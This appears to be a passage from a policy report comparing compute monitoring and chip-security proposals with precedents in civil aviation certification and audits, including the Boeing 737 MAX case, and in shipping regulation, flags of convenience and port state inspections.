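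The act demands less than its name suggests. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. This could be software that reports a chip's location, but the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also allows periodic audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the committee's version does not compel companies to install tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the commerce secretary may waive some of the rules. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, rightly notes that a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring the missing chips back for the day. The IAEA learned to make some of its visits at a few hours' notice, which leaves less time for this kind of concealment.

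Chip companies have been inconsistent about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

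On 30 November, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends data from the chips on each server to an Nvidia service. On the two newest generations, it can also use cryptography to confirm that a chip is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can then show BIS where their chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

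Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but it has named no penalties for customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not said when the new duty begins or how auditors will confirm a location. The company has better data on its chips than any government, but it earns money from the customers it is supposed to check.

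### What the hardware could report

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and grades each by how close it is to use. The grades rest on published work, so secret government or company projects may be further ahead. The methods most relevant to monitoring are these:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
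|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Ready now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Site visits | Which chips are in the building | Ready now | They take many staff and are not continuous |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Owners must report resales honestly |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Near-term, in software | It does not show who is using the chip |
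| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs research | It misses undeclared runs |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Whether all of them agreed to a run | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. The server measures the delay:

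distance ≤ 150 km × delay in milliseconds

A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km between the server and the chip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 1,900 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer but can't make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the signing key and puts it in another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check enforces a ban on shipping chips but not on renting them, because a customer in Shanghai can still use a chip in Singapore over the internet.

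On-chip meters would count a chip's operations directly. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. The blocks hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Together, the blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Current chips contain counters, but engineers designed these to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

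Monitors can also use software to try to recognise training from a cluster's use of power and network connections. Researchers have reached 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool the software, but even at that accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when few jobs are relevant. If 100 of 10,000 jobs on a cloud were training runs that a monitor cares about, and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it would catch 95 of the runs and raise 495 false alarms.

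An operator could also split a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have appeared in the records as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Cloud companies would have to pool their records to detect this.

These devices don't have to be unbreakable. A well-equipped state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical and would leave traces for inspectors to find, as a broken IAEA seal does. He considers tampering by a state during design or manufacture a more serious threat, since it could compromise every chip in a production run.

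### A ledger of 100,000 chips

A registry would use the same balance as nuclear accounting, with serial numbers in place of kilograms. Take an operator that starts the year with 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 100,000 |
| Deliveries | + 20,000 |
| Resales | − 8,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | − 5,000 |
| Expected stock on 31 December | 107,000 |
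| Stock found by inspectors | 106,200 |
| Missing | 800 |

Less than 1 per cent of the chips are missing, which might look like sloppy bookkeeping. But 800 such chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in twelve months. They would draw about 1.2 megawatts, no more than an ordinary server hall. The number of chips needed depends on the size of the run and the time available:

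| Size of hidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 8,000 |

A registry of this size would therefore have to be accurate to within about 0.7 per cent to rule out a year-long run at the European threshold, but only to within 7 per cent to rule out one at the Californian threshold.

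A careful operator could move 800 working chips elsewhere and report 5,800 failures instead of 5,000, and its records would still balance. Inspectors can detect this with little effort by requiring the operator to keep failed chips for inspection and asking to see a random sample. If 800 of the 5,800 chips reported as scrapped are missing, a sample of 21 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

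Resales are a bigger problem. If the operator sells 8,000 chips to a company in a country outside the registry, the ledger shows a legitimate sale and balances. Those chips are enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a year. To trace them, somebody has to match the seller's entry with the buyer's, and a national registry can do this only if the buyer reports to the same authority. This is the best practical argument for an international registry, and it doesn't depend on new technology.

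The ledger also cannot detect a forbidden run on declared chips. The 106,200 declared chips that the inspectors found could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 operations with about 7 per cent of the computing they can do in a year.

### From an American system to an international one

Ansari suggests that monitoring could grow in three layers. Countries would first regulate their own data centres using methods that are ready now. Pairs of states, such as the United States and China, would then agree on location checks and supply controls. A treaty with meters, proofs of training and inspections would come last. He compares this with nuclear history, saying that bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the main US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles date from 1972, four years after states signed that treaty, which weakens the comparison.

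A better precedent comes from the 1950s, when the United States supplied reactors and fuel to its allies and insisted on inspecting them itself under bilateral agreements. From 1963, beginning with Japan, it handed these inspections to the IAEA, so an international body took over checks that a supplier had made a condition of sale. The customers presumably preferred international inspectors to American ones, and Malaysia or Brazil might have the same preference for chips. Malaysia has already announced that its data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use, and a shared registry could give its government information about facilities on its own soil that Nvidia may know more about. In Mitrany's terms, this would be a service that gives states a reason to join.

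But Japan was an ally that wanted to buy American fuel, which the United States wanted to sell. The chip controls exist to deny China chips, so China gains nothing by helping them work. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Still, if a chip reports to an American company and a later law might allow Washington to switch it off, China has a reason to buy from Huawei instead. Ansari rates remote shut-off as politically speculative because it would concentrate so much power in one place. He suggests that requiring several governments to agree before anyone used it could be one answer, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

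The rules are also unstable. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it, and the government formally withdrew it in November 2026. The US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, while another measure attached to the defence bill would bar more advanced chips for at least 18 months. A foreign government that gave up its own monitoring to rely on the American system would be exposed to further changes in US policy.

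The American position may also weaken over time. The controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari's estimates of when that concentration might erode range from about 2032 to 2036. Even if serious development began now, secure meters might not be common until between 2032 and 2034. Developers have so far trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and such methods could make large, visible clusters less necessary.

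A chip registry seems the part of compute monitoring most likely to become international, provided the body that keeps it has no say in who may buy chips. Exporters, importers and cloud companies could report to it under common rules while each government continued to grant or refuse export licences. China might join if the registry covered chips in the United States in the same detail as chips in China. The present system falls far short of this, because export controls and the Chip Security Act apply only to chips that go abroad, and most of the world's AI computing power stays in the United States.

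## Civil aviation: national certificates and international audits

Few countries have the engineers to test an airliner, but nearly all let foreign airliners land. They rely on the manufacturer's home state, which examines each new type of aircraft, and on common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Model evaluation could work similarly, with a few developers' home states testing the frontier models that everybody uses. Other governments would have to decide how far to trust those tests, as they do with aircraft.

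### The Chicago Convention

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, begins by recognising in Article 1 that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled airline needs a state's permission to fly there. Article 3 exempts military, customs and police aircraft from the Convention.

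ICAO writes the standards for airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and much else. Its Council of 36 elected governments adopts them by a two-thirds majority, and they take effect unless most member states object. Under Article 38, a government that doesn't want to follow a standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members.

Opting out of an international standard can restrict where a state's aircraft may fly. If an aircraft falls short of a standard when it is certified, Article 39 requires its certificate to list the shortcomings. Article 40 then lets it enter another country only with that country's permission. Over the high seas, ICAO's own rules of the air apply (Article 12). This is the closest ICAO comes to legislating, and it has this power only where no state is sovereign.

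The Council reports breaches of the convention to members and can judge disputes between them. Under Article 87, members must close their airspace to any airline that ignores the outcome of a dispute. The Council first decided the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it found that Russia had broken its obligations in the shooting-down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

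### How an aircraft type gets its certificate

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate for its design from the aviation authority of its home state, known in aviation law as the state of design. Boeing goes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company and the authority first agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. The company then produces calculations and results from laboratory and flight tests. If these satisfy the authority, it issues the certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the state where its owner registers it.

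The rules put numbers on safety. Engineers sort possible failures by their consequences, and the worst ones have to be the rarest:

| Consequence of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

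Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If a false reading could bring the aircraft down, a single sensor is 10,000 times too unreliable. A designer can add a second sensor and make the system switch itself off when the two disagree. A crash would then require both to fail in the same hour, and if the failures are independent, the probability is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

per hour, ten times better than the rule demands.

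Article 33 obliges members to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This duty covers the certificate that the state of registry issues for a particular aircraft. The aircraft's design has a separate type certificate, which an importing country's authority normally "validates". Agreements such as the one between the United States and the EU allow the authority to concentrate on new or unusual features and accept the rest without repeating the checks. Under this form of mutual recognition, the importing country keeps the right to re-examine the design.

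### ICAO's audits of governments

ICAO does not inspect manufacturers or airlines. Since 1999 it has instead audited governments, to find out whether they supervise their own aviation industries properly. ICAO had covered 187 member states by the start of 2025. Its auditors work through a long list of questions, such as whether inspectors have a legal right of access to aircraft and whether the authority follows up the problems they find. The score is simple:

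effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with satisfactory answers to 483 of 700 applicable questions scores 69 per cent. ICAO announced in July 2026 that this was the world average in 2025.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* breaks the average down into eight elements of supervision, for 159 states:

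| Element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| A functioning authority | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving known safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five elements, which cover what a state has set up, but by only 3.7 on the last three, which cover how it uses what it has set up. A country might similarly raise its score in an AI audit on these lines by passing a law and founding a testing institute, even if the institute seldom tested anything.

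The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO issues one when a state lets an operator, such as an airline, keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The government must report regularly on its progress in fixing the problem. ICAO can't ground any operator itself, but its *USOAP Results* page explains that all member states receive the detailed findings so they can take whatever action they think necessary.

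According to ICAO (2025), nine significant safety concerns were open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft and put them on its own register while they were still registered elsewhere, mainly in Bermuda and Ireland. Article 18 of the Chicago Convention allows an aircraft only one valid registration. ICAO was willing to issue its most serious finding against a major power, but Russian airlines continued to fly the aircraft within Russia.

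The audits also need governments to cooperate. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities and seven postponements for 2025. Even if all 20 had been full audits, each member would get one only about every ten years at that rate. ICAO is considering a time limit on old results. It borrows many of its auditors from national authorities, including those of China and the United States.

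### Closing the market to an airline

The United States began auditing foreign governments' oversight of aviation before ICAO did. According to the US Federal Register, the FAA set up its programme in 1992 and began publishing the results in 1994. ICAO started voluntary assessments soon afterwards and extended them to all member states in 1999. The United States had also inspected its nuclear customers before the IAEA did.

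When a foreign airline applies for a permit, the Transportation Department asks the FAA to evaluate the airline's home authority. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates the country's ability to supervise its airlines against ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country in Category 2, the failing grade, may usually keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones or sell seats under a flight number shared with an American airline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019) describes one downgrade to Category 2. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and the authority shared by six eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

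The penalty can matter to large countries too. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not open routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, but American competitors could.

The EU goes further and bans some airlines. The European Commission has published a list of them since 2006, with advice from national experts. In June 2025 it contained 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries whose authorities the EU considered unable to supervise any airline properly. A well-run airline can therefore lose access to Europe because of its government's failings, which gives it a reason to press that government for reform.

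After ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights that spring. ICAO published a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, its lower safety rating, in December. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until April 2025. ICAO, a functional body, supplied the standards and much of the evidence, while territorial authorities imposed the penalties, as they also do when they restrict banks from countries with weak money-laundering controls.

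### Did the audits and bans make flying safer?

Much of the evidence comes from ICAO, which has an interest in the answer. Its triennial report compares fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection based on actual traffic growth and the lowest accident rate before 1999. Accidents fell well below the projection. But the comparison has no control group of unaudited states, and ICAO gives part of the credit to better technology and other safety measures. Airlines were installing much better ground-proximity warnings during the same years.

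ICAO also compared the scores of states audited more than once. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3, for an average gain of 4.9 points. ICAO interprets this as a benefit of auditing. That may be part of the explanation, but governments also know the questions in advance, and very low scores tend to rise at the next audit anyway. Scores can also change quickly. Dickson Omobola, a Nigerian journalist, reports that Nigeria's rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent after a single follow-up visit in 2026.

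The effect of bans is just as hard to judge. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of these bans in June 2018, by which time Indonesia's ICAO score had risen to about 80 per cent. Indonesia was also under pressure from the FAA and ICAO, so it is difficult to tell how much the EU bans contributed.

Crashes would be the best outcome measure, but they are too rare. Scheduled airlines had 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 and 0.11 in 2025. A country with 200,000 departures a year would have one about every 19 years at the first rate and every 45 years at the second, so nobody could tell from its accident record whether an audit had worked. Even the worldwide count is small. It fell from ten to four, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in eleven if the underlying risk had not changed. Deaths rose from 296 to 387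 because one crash killed 260 people. AI auditors would have the same trouble with rare disasters and would probably end up scoring procedures too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it seemed too high, based on a reading from one sensor at a time.

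American law allows the FAA to delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA still described the weaker version. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

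A lot depended on that assumption. With the sensor in the earlier example, which fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 350 aircraft flying ten hours a day would have about 13 false readings a year.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Jakarta, killing 189 people. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. False sensor readings had set off MCAS in both accidents.

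Other countries normally follow the state of design in such a case. This time China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for doing so. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world. China and the EU may have had commercial motives, since China was in a trade dispute with Washington and was developing a competitor to the 737, and Europe has Airbus. But Australia and Singapore, which build no airliners, also suspended MAX flights.

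EASA had largely relied on the FAA's work when it validated the MAX in 2017. Before letting the aircraft return to service, EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, examined the flight controls well beyond MCAS, and flew its own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX that November and EASA in January 2021. EASA added conditions, including a temporary ban on some high-precision landing approaches, and got Boeing to agree to develop a third source of the data that had wrongly triggered MCAS. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. By then, Boeing had admitted in a settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

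ICAO's audits would not have caught the error. They check whether a government has a sound system, not whether a particular safety assessment is right, and ICAO had scored the United States well above the world average. A second authority, EASA, helped because it had engineers who could redo the work. It had them because it certifies Airbus. Most countries have no such engineers and could only choose which large authority to believe.

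### From aircraft types to AI models

People who want common rules for AI often cite ICAO. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) treats it as an example to follow in setting worldwide standards. Such standards would also suit a company that sells the same models everywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names ICAO among the precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A later proposal would have an international body certify states rather than developers.

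The 737 MAX is a warning for model evaluation because AI developers, like Boeing, know their product better than any regulator and supply much of the evidence about it. They can also alter a model after the tests, as Boeing altered MCAS after the safety assessment. A home state's certificate would therefore need to specify which changes require a new test, and at least one other state would need enough access and skill to repeat the important tests. This may be difficult between rival states. China's aviation authority certified the C919, which competes with the 737, in September 2022, but by 2025 neither the FAA nor EASA had accepted the certificate.

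Aviation's numerical safety targets are harder to apply to AI models. Engineers show that a new aircraft meets a failure rate of one in a billion hours by calculating it from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying the aircraft for three billion hours. An AI model has no such parts, so a tester can only sample its behaviour. To be 95 per cent confident that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in a million requests, the tester needs about three million requests in a row without a dangerous answer. This holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and an attacker will look for requests unlike those tested.

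Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for treaty standards to stay current. A new ICAO standard takes about two years to adopt, and under Article 41 an airworthiness standard does not apply to aircraft types submitted for certification within three years of its adoption. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a comparable AI standard would exempt several generations of models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists this pace of change among the main difficulties for a standard-setting body. Aviation authorities have also had decades to agree on what makes a good test, whereas AI testers still disagree about what a low score means.

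Exclusion would also be less effective for AI models than for aircraft. An airliner has to land somewhere, and Article 16 allows the authorities there to search it and inspect its papers. A government can stop a company from selling access to a model within its borders, but if the developer has published the weights, people there can download them and run the model on their own computers.

ICAO's way of auditing governments may be easier to copy for compute monitoring. An international body could check whether each country keeps an accurate chip registry and inspects its own data centres, which stay in place for years. Its auditors would need access to the national authority's records and would sometimes accompany national inspectors, but they would not have to examine any models.

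## Shipping: flags of convenience, private surveyors and port inspections

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the authority of the country where it designs its aircraft, but a shipowner can choose which country regulates its ships. A Greek company can register a Korean-built tanker in Liberia, and Liberia then becomes responsible for the ship's safety even if the ship never goes there. Shipping therefore shows how territorial authorities behave when the firms they supervise can switch to another authority.

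### Rules from London, enforcement by the flag state

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London with 176 member states, writes the rules on ships' construction, equipment, crews and pollution. Governments adopt changes to the main pollution treaty, MARPOL, by a two-thirds majority. A change then takes effect unless a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.

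The IMO audits governments, much as ICAO does, but it cannot inspect or detain a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship, responsible for supervising it. On the high seas, hardly anyone else may interfere with the ship. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state without defining one. A 1986 treaty that would have defined the link never came into force, and the IMO acknowledges that no binding international framework regulates registration, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026).

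Many countries therefore run what UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) calls open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships and ask little about nationality. Critics call them flags of convenience. They usually offer owners low taxes and freedom to hire a crew from anywhere, and some also offer very little supervision. Registration fees are useful income for a small country, so it has a reason not to drive its customers away.

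UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives the carrying capacity of the largest registers on 1 January 2026:

| Flag | Capacity (million tons) | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% |
| Panama | 350 | 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% |
| Singapore and Hong Kong together | about 335 | 13% |

Greek companies own 397 million tons of shipping, more than any other country's, but ships under the Greek flag totalled only 53 million tons a year earlier. The three largest registers have about 45 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, so with one more large register they could block a change to MARPOL. MARPOL's tonnage rule thus gives extra weight to the states that have attracted the most ships.

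### Surveyors whom the shipowner pays

Most flag states lack enough surveyors to examine ships around the world, so they mostly delegate the work to private bodies called classification societies. These began in the eighteenth century, when London insurers wanted to know the condition of the ships they covered. A society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery, checks the ship's design and surveys the ship every year, with a much more thorough survey every five years. An owner without a society's certificate can hardly get insurance or cargo. The same society usually also issues the flag state's official safety certificates. The owner chooses the society, pays it and can switch to another.

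On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Corrosion had weakened the hull. RINA, an Italian classification society, had taken over the ship's classification from a French society the year before. Its surveyor had noticed corrosion a few weeks before the accident but let the ship keep sailing until a closer examination. In 2008 a French court convicted RINA and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, of causing pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA had argued that it shared Malta's state immunity because it was acting for Malta.

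The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker under the Bahamian flag, began leaking off north-western Spain in November 2002. Spain ordered it out to sea, where it broke up six days later and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had surveyed the tanker and found it fit to sail. Spain sued the bureau in New York and lost in 2012 because the judges did not find enough evidence that the bureau had been reckless.

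Both cases show how hard it was to hold a surveyor responsible, since one society claimed the protection of a state and the other escaped liability. Neither case proves that a surveyor was lenient with a ship to keep a customer.

European governments responded by withdrawing single-hull tankers sooner and supervising the societies more closely. Inspectors from a new EU agency now check the societies' work, and since 2009 the European Commission has been able to fine the societies up to 5 per cent of their turnover from that work. The larger societies also agreed not to accept a ship from one another until its owner had done any overdue repairs, so owners gain less by switching to a more lenient surveyor.

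Owners still pay, but inspections in port now provide an independent check. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report of a group of mostly European port authorities, counts the detentions for which inspectors held a classification society partly responsible. These are some of its results for 2023 to 2025:

| Society | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
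| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to a small society whose customers have older ships, but the worst rate here is about 70 times the best. A poor score makes a society's customers more likely to face inspection.

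### How ports choose which ships to inspect

A ship in port is on the port state's territory, so the state can inspect it whatever flag it flies. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany, 14 European authorities agreed in Paris to inspect ships systematically and share the results. The Paris agreement now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, though the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover most other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system. Inspectors apply the IMO's rules even to ships from countries that haven't ratified them, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of them.

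Since 2011 the Paris members have used points to decide which ships to inspect most often:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2 |
| Classification society with a low score | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in three years | 1 |

A ship with five points is high-risk and due for inspection every five to six months. A 20-year-old bulk carrier under the flag of the Comoros reaches five points on type, age and flag alone. Standard ships are due every ten to twelve months, and low-risk ships every two to three years. To qualify as low-risk, a ship needs, among other things, a flag on the white list whose government has been through an IMO audit.

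The members calculate the lists from three years of inspections. They regard 7 per cent as an acceptable detention rate and allow for chance, so a flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. For the Comoros, with 254 inspections, the limit is 25 detentions, and its ships had 59. A similar formula, with the last two terms subtracted, gives the limit for the white list. The standard for that list is not very demanding. Panama is on it with a detention rate of 5.9 per cent, while the average for 2025 was 4.18 per cent.

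In 2025 Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60 per cent of them and detained 688 ships until the owners had fixed the most serious faults. They banned 19 ships from the region's ports, mostly after repeated detentions. The detention rate was higher than before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular type of fault.

These inspections seem to have changed how registers compete. An owner who wants to avoid port delays has a reason to prefer a register with a good record, even if the register's main attraction is low tax. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are also on the white list, with detention rates of 4.4 and 3.2 per cent over three years. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports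 that the five largest open registers each had at most one bad mark.

It is harder to show that the inspections prevent accidents. In 2008, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff reported from Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 that a ship's faults fell by 63 per cent by its next inspection. That suggests owners repair their ships, although a ship with an unusually bad result would tend to do better next time anyway. The Asia-Pacific agreement claims a strong correlation between its detention rate and the casualty rate in its region (World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But this is its own assessment, and newer ships could have lowered both rates.

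### The shadow fleet

Port inspections work only on ships that enter a port where somebody inspects them. Since Western governments imposed sanctions on Russian oil, hundreds of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance have carried it past European coasts without stopping. Many used open registers until Western governments put pressure on the registers. Barbados and Palau then removed all the sanctioned ships in this "shadow fleet", and Panama cut their number by almost two-thirds, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026).

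Some of the ships then sailed under false flags, claiming to be registered in a country that had never registered them or in a register that didn't exist. By November 2026 the IMO had identified 587 falsely flagged ships of all kinds, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). In April the IMO issued guidelines asking registers to check owners more carefully, but it can't make them do so.

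A false flag leaves a ship legally stateless, and Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets any warship board a ship it reasonably suspects of being stateless. European navies have used this power more often since late 2025. The number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026.

Many owners turned to Russia's flag. The research group CREA, in *Russian flag refuge* (2026), counts 107 ships that joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026. One tanker, now called the *Phoenix*, had sailed under several flags, including those of Liberia, Mongolia and Gabon, and had falsely flown Benin's. French commandos boarded it in 2025, but The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) explains that it can no longer be boarded as a stateless ship because its Russian registration is genuine. Pressure had worked on small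 registers that needed Western goodwill, but it failed once a powerful state wanted the ships to keep sailing.

### The vote on shipping emissions

In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a gradually tightening limit on greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded it. The rules would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Revenue from the charges would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change.

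Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. President Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. American officials also mentioned port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the plan too, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

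Talks in September 2026 left the framework largely intact, but negotiators could not agree on a text in November. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that some delegations had begun to argue that MARPOL's air-pollution rules cannot include compulsory payments. On 4 December the IMO postponed adoption until October 2027. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* adds that members may replace the framework with a weaker one, and that Tuvalu is threatening to go to the international courts. Since the rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, they cannot start before February 2029.

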